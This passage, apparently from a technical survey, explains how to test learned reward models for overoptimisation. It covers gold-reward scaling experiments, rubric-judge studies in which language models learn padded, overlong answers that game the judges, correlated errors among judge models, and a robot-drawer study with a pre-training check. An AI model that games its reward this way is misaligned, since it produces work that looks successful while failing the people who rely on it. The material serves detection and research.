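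Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, though in artificial settings. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, then measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of the best policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Details of the calculation mattered at least as much as the choice between the three. Measuring sizes and distances by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while pairing EPIC's canonicalisation with a measure based on the single largest difference cut its correlation to 0.052.

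In larger environments, a tester has to estimate the distances from samples, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance from the original reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reverse of the original. These estimates are in the right order, so they can help rank candidate rewards, but 0.90 on its own would wrongly suggest a large difference. For language models, even high agreement with human comparisons is a poor guide to the result of training.

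### A fault that nobody sampled

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, "Mirage", to make their own method fail. It is identical to the PointMaze reference except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal. A random policy seldom reaches that spot, and going there does not help an expert policy reach the true goal. On the random policy's transitions, Mirage was at a distance of 0.017 from the reference, closer than any of the four learned rewards. On the expert's transitions, the distance was 0.00005. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, about as low as the return for the worst reward in the table.

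The regret bound still holds, because the best policy for Mirage should spend much of its time in a place that the samples hardly contain, which makes $K$ enormous. But calculating $K$ requires knowing what that policy does, and the distance was meant to make training it unnecessary. Human rankings are also limited by what the samples contain. If none of 12 rollouts goes near the false goal, the reward orders all 66 pairs as the true reward would, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 1. Ranking another 1,000 rollouts from the same source would probably leave it at 1.

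The mixture of the random policy and the expert did expose the fault, with a distance of 0.397. The expert's moves took the point round the wall, and the random moves then made it stray from the goal. In a small maze, this was enough to reach the one bad spot. With a robot or a language model, the reward could be wrong in far more places, and a tester cannot know in advance which mixture of behaviours would reach them. A policy trained on the faulty reward has an incentive to reach those places, so its rollouts are a natural place to look.

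## Training against a stand-in for the true reward

Training a policy on a reward and then scoring it with a more trustworthy measure can expose errors in cases that no tester thought to sample. Human judges are the obvious choice for the scoring, but tracking a policy closely through training takes more judgements than most projects can collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

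### The gold reward experiment

The large model is the gold reward model, and its scores count as the true reward by definition. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They then followed four steps.

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept back for validation.
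2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from the comparisons. These were the proxies. Their training data showed which response had won but not the gold scores.
3. The researchers optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy.
4. They scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and plotted the two scores against the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy.

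To make the curves comparable, they shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

The proxy score kept rising as optimisation went on, but the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. An ordinary project has only the proxy score and whatever human ratings it can pay for, so its developers could easily train well past the gold score's peak without noticing.

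### Best-of-n sampling and the shape of the curves

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy at all. The initial policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence follows from a formula:

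$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.19 for the best of 2, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one that a small proxy of 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored this answer far higher than the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts vary erratically, but averages over many prompts give smooth curves.

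Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score over the initial policy is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces the gain. Both need to be fitted separately for each method. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory, but the first, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The second has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails very close to the initial policy.

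The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e^{a/b - 1}.$$

With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. It returns to zero when $\log d = a/b$, at $d \approx 12.2$ and a KL divergence of about 148.

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
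|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.00 | −0.84 |

Training achieves four fifths of the possible gain by a KL divergence of 4, so on this curve stopping much too early does less harm than stopping much too late.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance. But the KL divergences of the two methods are not comparable. Best-of-n only picks among responses generated by the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Each reinforcement learning step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed much more KL divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked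 much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, modest changes in it have large effects. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

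More data also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than making one, whereas a single pass over 8,000 gave a much better score.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In Pan and colleagues' motorway simulation, by contrast, only the larger policies found the exploit. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warn that the curves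 may break down for policies that can.

At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping the run early. The researchers caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Another option is to collect fresh labels partway through training and train a new proxy on them. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each round and the distances $d$ add up, the formula implies that with $k$ rounds the peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. This prediction is unreliable for large $k$ because it implies unlimited gains, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

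*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The gold scorer was GPT-4, which compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. The policies' win rates rose and fell in the same way, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. With loose KL constraints, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

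### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. In September 2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias) examined how far a policy should move when its proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons.

Their theory treats alignment as picking a winner. Each possible response has a true value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about the rest, so nobody can expect to do better than choosing the best of those $2M$. The best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Limiting the KL divergence to $K$ sets a second ceiling, and together they give

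$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable choice of comparisons and initial policy, a policy can achieve a gain of the same order.

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy cannot raise the ceiling on the gain. With $p$ set to 1 for simplicity, this happens at $K = 7.6$ for 1,000 comparisons and $K = 12.2$ for 100,000. A hundred times as much data allows only 4.6 more units of KL divergence and raises the ceiling by about 27%. The formula levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, so it indicates where further optimisation stops helping but not how much harm it does.

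A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, for $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ once the labels contained realistic noise. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence for the square root.

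These fits describe how high the gold score peaked but not the KL divergence at which it peaked, so the advice to let the KL divergence grow with $\log M$ rests on the theory. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled responses by their proxy scores. Reinforcement learning uses KL divergence so differently that a developer could not apply a specific KL limit from these experiments to it.

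### Gold scorers on real projects

Outside such experiments, no scorer is right by definition, so developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and grade them with a more trusted scorer now and then.

Human raters can stand in for the true reward. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying training on preferences, crowdworkers compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed reference model. As optimisation raised the learned reward, the policies' win rate rose and then fell. Rating one policy on 805 instructions cost $242, so rating 30 checkpoints would cost about $7,300. Each win rate had a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so a drop of less than about 5 points between two checkpoints could be due to chance.

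A stronger language model is a cheaper judge, though still too expensive to use at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used one periodically during training on medical questions. The reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "mentions the usual age range". A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. GPT-4o-mini judged every response during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, both graded responses to 1,000 prompts outside the training set.

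The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points. Meanwhile, the reward on the medical training prompts was around 98%, which on its own would have suggested that training was very successful.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three judges from different developers to check the criteria that the policy had newly "learned" to meet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training on medical questions. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

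Some tasks have a ground truth. In simulated control, a programmer can often compute the true reward directly, as Pan and colleagues did for their traffic and insulin tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a coding environment that tracks a known true reward throughout training. Labelled answers can also provide a ground truth. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476-step run, the model's proxy reward rose while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, measured on only 84 questions. Over the whole run, measured on 320 questions, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 changed from wrong to right.

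Ground truth may cover only part of what people want. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the score from a helpfulness reward model rose during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell, and describes this as reward hacking. The result shows that optimising the helpfulness score made the policy worse at programming contests, but contest results cannot rule out that it also became more helpful in conversation.

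### Shared blind spots

The main objection is that a gold model is itself a proxy. If it makes the same mistakes as the reward under test, both scores will rise when the policy exploits a shared mistake. The riddle is a small example. Of 30,000 responses, the one the proxy scored highest said that a pothole lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model also scored this response above "A sponge", at 0.55 against 0.48.

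Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how such errors arise. They pretrained a network on general text five times, changing only the random seed, and turned each result into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then used one reward model to select the best of $n$ responses and scored the selected response with the others. Models that shared the selector's pretraining run gave the response higher scores than models that did not. Eisenstein and colleagues add that an earlier experiment, which trained on one reward model and measured with another, may have understated reward hacking because both models came from the same pretraining data. Some exploits, such as overlong answers, received inflated scores from every reward model they had.

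Judges from different companies are not as independent as they look either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models judging pairs of responses were wrong on the same pairs. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Five small open models, each prompted in two different ways to make ten judges, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three of them were worth only 1.4. Adding weaker open models to a group of frontier judges brought in more independent evidence, but it did not produce the most accurate majority vote on the main benchmark, where those three did better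 alone.

Judges can also share a blind spot because they receive the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare a trained medical policy with the initial one. The three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the initial policy on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on what a response should contain. A gold judge that uses the same rubric as the training judge can therefore catch errors in applying the rubric, but will tend to miss problems the rubric doesn't cover.

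Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the proxy's curve rises. This is correct, but a bias can also vary as the policy changes. For example, a judge that dislikes long answers would show a decline if answers grew longer and stayed equally good. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, so they read responses from late in training. They found repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content, and every late response to the science questions reached the length limit. This evidence makes a real decline in quality a much more likely explanation than a biased judge.

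Shared errors mostly raise the gold score of a hacked policy, so they hide reward hacking more often than they make it appear where there is none. A decline in the gold score despite them is therefore fairly strong evidence of reward hacking. The objection mainly weakens tests that find no reward hacking.

Another approach is to give the training judge known biases, as in the testbed described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers then know what the policy is exploiting without having to trust a gold model. This is useful for studying how reward hacking develops, but provides little evidence about which biases a real judge has.

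For a real reward, the best remedy is probably some ground truth. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models supplied the reward, which kept rising late in training while the policy's accuracy on school maths problems fell. Known answers exposed an error that all these evaluators had missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. It recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. For the same reason, the gold judge should if possible come from a different model family from both the policy and the training judge.

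### Reading the two curves

If the proxy score rises between two checkpoints while the gold score falls, the two scorers rank the checkpoints in opposite orders. The proxy is then misspecified relative to the gold scorer, whatever the cause, provided that both scored the same responses and the changes are too large to be chance. Both conditions are easy to violate. For example, if the proxy score comes from training prompts and the gold score from new ones, the policy may only have overfitted to the training prompts.

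A gap between the proxy and gold curves is much weaker evidence of a problem than a fall in the gold curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constant error leaves the proxy's ranking of responses unchanged. Even a widening gap can result from random error alone. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score on average. The gap keeps growing, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the falls they observed must have another cause, most likely that the proxies had learned rules that stop working outside their training data, such as "longer answers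 are better".

The absence of a fall is weak evidence that a reward is sound, because the run may have been too short to show one. In the worked example, a developer who stopped at a KL divergence of 15 would have seen only improvement, but a longer run with the same reward would have passed the peak soon afterwards. A more capable policy might also find an exploit that the tested one missed.

The test's labels may also have been too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* repeated its experiment with a single GPT-4 prompt in place of the human raters, both to supply the training comparisons and to evaluate the results. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human raters about as often as another human did (65% against 66%), yet the overoptimisation disappeared. Best-of-1,024 sampling also looked much better than reinforcement learning, which was not true with human raters. The paper suggests that GPT-4's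 labels were too consistent and so produced an unusually good reward model. Overoptimisation returned when the experiment used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. A test with a gold model should therefore use labels about as noisy as the real ones, or it will make the real reward look safer than it is.

Both curves are also averages over many prompts, so the gold score can keep rising while one serious kind of failure becomes more common.

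## Why an accurate reward can still be exploited, and a check on the initial policy

Developers often trust a reward because it gives successful rollouts higher scores than failed ones before training, and because the policy's success rate, measured independently of the reward, rises during training.

1. The reward scores good outcomes above bad ones with high accuracy.
2. As a policy trains on the reward, independently measured success rises.
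3. So the reward is sound, and training on it does not encourage behaviour that people would reject.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The first premise is usually based on an average over a fixed set of outcomes, so it gives little information about outcomes that are rare in that set but may become common during training. The second premise treats all failures alike. If success rises from 20% to 30%, total failures fall from 80% to 70%, but dangerous failures could still rise from 10% to 30% while harmless ones fall from 70% to 40%.

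### Low error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on the first premise by showing theoretically that low error on the reward model's training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

A reward model can have a low average error on the initial policy's responses and still be exploited, as an invented example shows. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of those responses have a true value of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one has a true value of −1, but the reward model scores it 4. The average error is only 0.005 points. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, however, the policy that maximises the training objective gives the bad response about 75% of the time. The average error on its responses is about 750 times higher, at 3.7 points, and their average true value is −0.75.

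*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the same effect with an upper bound on the reward model's error on the trained policy's responses. The bound depends on the reward model's error on the kind of data it learned from, and on a coefficient that amplifies this error as the policy's responses move away from those data. An ordinary accuracy test estimates only the error, not the coefficient. The bound also assumes that the policy never produces a response that those data could not have contained, which is hard to verify in practice.

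### What test accuracy predicts

The theory leaves open how often this happens with real reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on test comparisons. They then optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, and divided the first policy's gain in gold score by the second's.

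Accuracy and this fraction had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. That is high enough to use accuracy to rule out poor reward models. But reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality, so accuracy is a weak basis for choosing between two good ones.

Accuracy would be a much better guide if a proxy's errors were pure random noise. With such noise, and with normally distributed scores and errors, accuracy would determine how much gold reward each extra point of proxy reward brings. Some proxies clearly departed from this relationship, and for some pairs the gold score fell under optimisation, which such noise cannot explain. Wen and colleagues also drew the test responses from the model they would later optimise, but this did not consistently improve the predictions. Using several responses per prompt raised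 the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to at most 0.69.

A poorly built test can be far worse. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of testing 14 reward models on school mathematics. They fitted curves to the proxy and gold scores under best-of-n sampling and defined the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve. Measuring it took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so a test that predicts it with less compute would be useful.

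The maths part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Scores on this design explained at most 3% of the variation in overoptimisation. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart without checking any mathematics. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and took the incorrect ones from a range of models, scores explained 60% to 82% of the variation. The best design, which explained 84% to 94%, compared three correct solutions with three incorrect ones, all from various models, and gave credit only if every correct solution scored higher than every incorrect one.

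Kim and colleagues warn against pushing this further, because the tests that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Harder tests still seem to help in general. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that reward models score about 20 points lower on their new benchmark than on the original, and that the new benchmark correlates highly with results after both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which test for a reward model's shortcomings, predict those results better than average scores do. Pan and colleagues had likewise seen reward hacking with proxies that correlated positively with the true reward.

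### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In an October 2026 experiment, both premises of the argument were true, but its conclusion was false. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model that uses eight video frames to estimate the probability that the robot has carried out a given instruction.

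The simulator records exactly how far each drawer moves, so Luo and colleagues could label every rollout without using the reward. A rollout was a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It was a wrong-drawer failure if the robot didn't do that but pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. Every other rollout was an "other failure", and in most of these the robot achieved little.

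Five training runs used Robometer as the reward, and another five used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run took 5,040 rollouts, and the researchers tested all the policies on the same 512 cases.

| | Success | Wrong-drawer failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.8% |
| After training on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
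| After training on the simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 53.2% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Both rates rose in all five runs. Runs trained on the simulator's measure, with the same task, initial policy and training method, produced 9.2 points fewer wrong-drawer failures (p = 0.008), which isolates the reward as the cause. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave similar results to Robometer.

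The total failure rate fell from 83% to 73%, but wrong-drawer failures rose from a sixth of all failures to a third. Someone who watched only the success rate would have seen steady progress and missed this change. The overoptimisation curves from the previous experiments would not have shown it either if success had been the gold score, because success never fell.

A related study on a second drawer layout followed individual test cases through training. Across five runs, 302 cases that had first failed without involving the wrong drawer became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 went from success to the wrong drawer. Training therefore mostly turned ineffective attempts into effective ones, although some of these were on the wrong drawer.

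### How easy failures hide hard ones

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, with an AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from all failures in the initial policy's rollouts. When the failures were limited to wrong-drawer ones, the AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than chance.

Both figures can be true because AUROC is an average over pairs. Let $w$ be the share of all failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues point out that the AUROC for successes against all failures is then a weighted average of the AUROCs against each kind of failure:

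$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{other}}.$$

The initial policy's 512 rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, so the wrong-drawer share of failures was $w = 72/424$, or 0.17. The AUROC between successes and other failures was 0.914, which gives an overall AUROC of $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.85$. About five in six comparisons were between a success and a rollout in which the robot neither succeeded nor made the wrong-drawer error, and those pairs are easy to rank correctly.

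The formula also shows that the overall figure is a poor measure of how well Robometer separates wrong-drawer failures from successes. The total would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored them all below. On the second drawer layout, where Luo and colleagues pooled rollouts from before and during training, the total was 0.813 even though Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not.

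To find the source of the error, they gave Robometer the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60). Robometer's scores evidently depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

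### Which outcomes training makes more common

A near-tie between successes and wrong-drawer failures does not by itself explain why both increased. The explanation comes from the training objective with a KL penalty. For a policy $\pi$, an initial policy $\pi_0$ and a reward $r(\tau)$ for each rollout $\tau$, define

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

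Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\big(\pi^*(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)\big)$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Researchers call $\pi^*$ an exponential tilt of the initial policy.

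Adding up the rollouts in a class of outcomes $c$, such as wrong-drawer failures, gives the share of that class after the tilt:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

Under weak optimisation, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The formula then simplifies to

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\Big(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\Big),$$

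where $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward of the class and $\bar r$ is the mean over all the initial policy's rollouts. An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It does not have to score higher than success.

Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all rollouts, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The last column of the table below uses the approximation with $\beta = 2$, a value chosen for illustration.

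| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | Difference from overall mean | Share after a weak tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 20% |
| Wrong-drawer failure | 14% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 16% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 64% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common as the other failures become less common, as happened in training. To stop wrong-drawer failures from increasing, a reward would have to score them well below 0.61 if its scores for success stayed the same.

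Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the mean. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that successes always score 0.5, while 99 in 100 failures score 0 and the other scores 10. Failures have the lower mean, 0.1, and a weak tilt makes them rarer. But with $\beta = 1$, the average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 221 for failures and 1.65 for successes, so if the two were equally common at first, failures end up with more than 99% of the total.

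Luo and colleagues saw this stronger effect in a smaller experiment, in which they froze the policy's network and let training choose only among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that the network turns into movements. In two runs against Robometer, the gold score did show the familiar fall, with successes dropping from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 cases. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

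The frozen-network experiments also allowed a numerical test of the formula, because it gives the optimal choice among the 24 sequences almost exactly. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training method, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In the drawer runs against Robometer, the growth of wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the simple difference in means, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and those failures. There were only five such runs, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

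### What an outcome competes with

A failure's score should be compared with the overall mean only if the failure can take the place of any other rollout. That was not the case in Luo and colleagues' second task, where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or nearly the same red. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, about three quarters of its stacks used the cube in the first position, whether that was the target or the decoy. A rollout that stacked the decoy therefore took the place of one that stacked the target, so its score should be compared with the mean for successful stacks.

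Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position. With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted that wrong stacks would grow. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, so the rule predicted no growth. It also predicted no growth for a third arrangement, where the target was in the first position and training alternated between the near-red and blue decoys.

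The researchers made these predictions before training, and all three were right. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%. The two arrangements that differ only in the positions of two swapped cubes are especially good evidence, because they shared the same reward model, policy and objects.

But the result depended on choosing the right comparison. Wrong stacks scored above the mean of all rollouts in both the second arrangement (mean 0.34) and the third (mean 0.30), so using that mean as the baseline would have raised two false alarms. In the drawer task, comparing wrong-drawer failures with successes would have missed the problem, because the failures scored lower (0.61 against 0.64). The third arrangement also required assuming that the policy makes one choice of position for both decoy colours.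 Applying the rule to each colour separately would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red decoy. A tester therefore has to study how the initial policy behaves before using the rule, and may get this step wrong.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps.

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation cases.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
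3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

Their checks used between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Using fewer rollouts saves computing time, but the saving in labelling matters more. A person can watch a few hundred videos and note which drawer opened, but a learned reward is meant to spare people from labelling every rollout in a training run.

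The table gives all nine results. The comparison mean averages over all rollouts for the drawer and over successful stacks for the cubes. The last column is the change in wrong-object failures minus their change under a reward computed from the simulator's true state.

| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Comparison mean | Prediction | Wrong-object rate | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
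| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | growth* | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | growth | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | growth | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | growth* | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | none | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | growth | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
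| Cubes, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | none | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | none | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target first, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | none | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

*Prediction made after training. The other seven came before it.

All nine predictions were correct, including four of no growth, so the check does more than flag every learned reward. But the evidence is narrower than nine independent successes would be, because the studies cover only two tasks and eight of the nine use some form of Robometer. The cube studies also all share an initial policy, as do four of the five drawer studies.

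### On a real robot, and with a repaired reward

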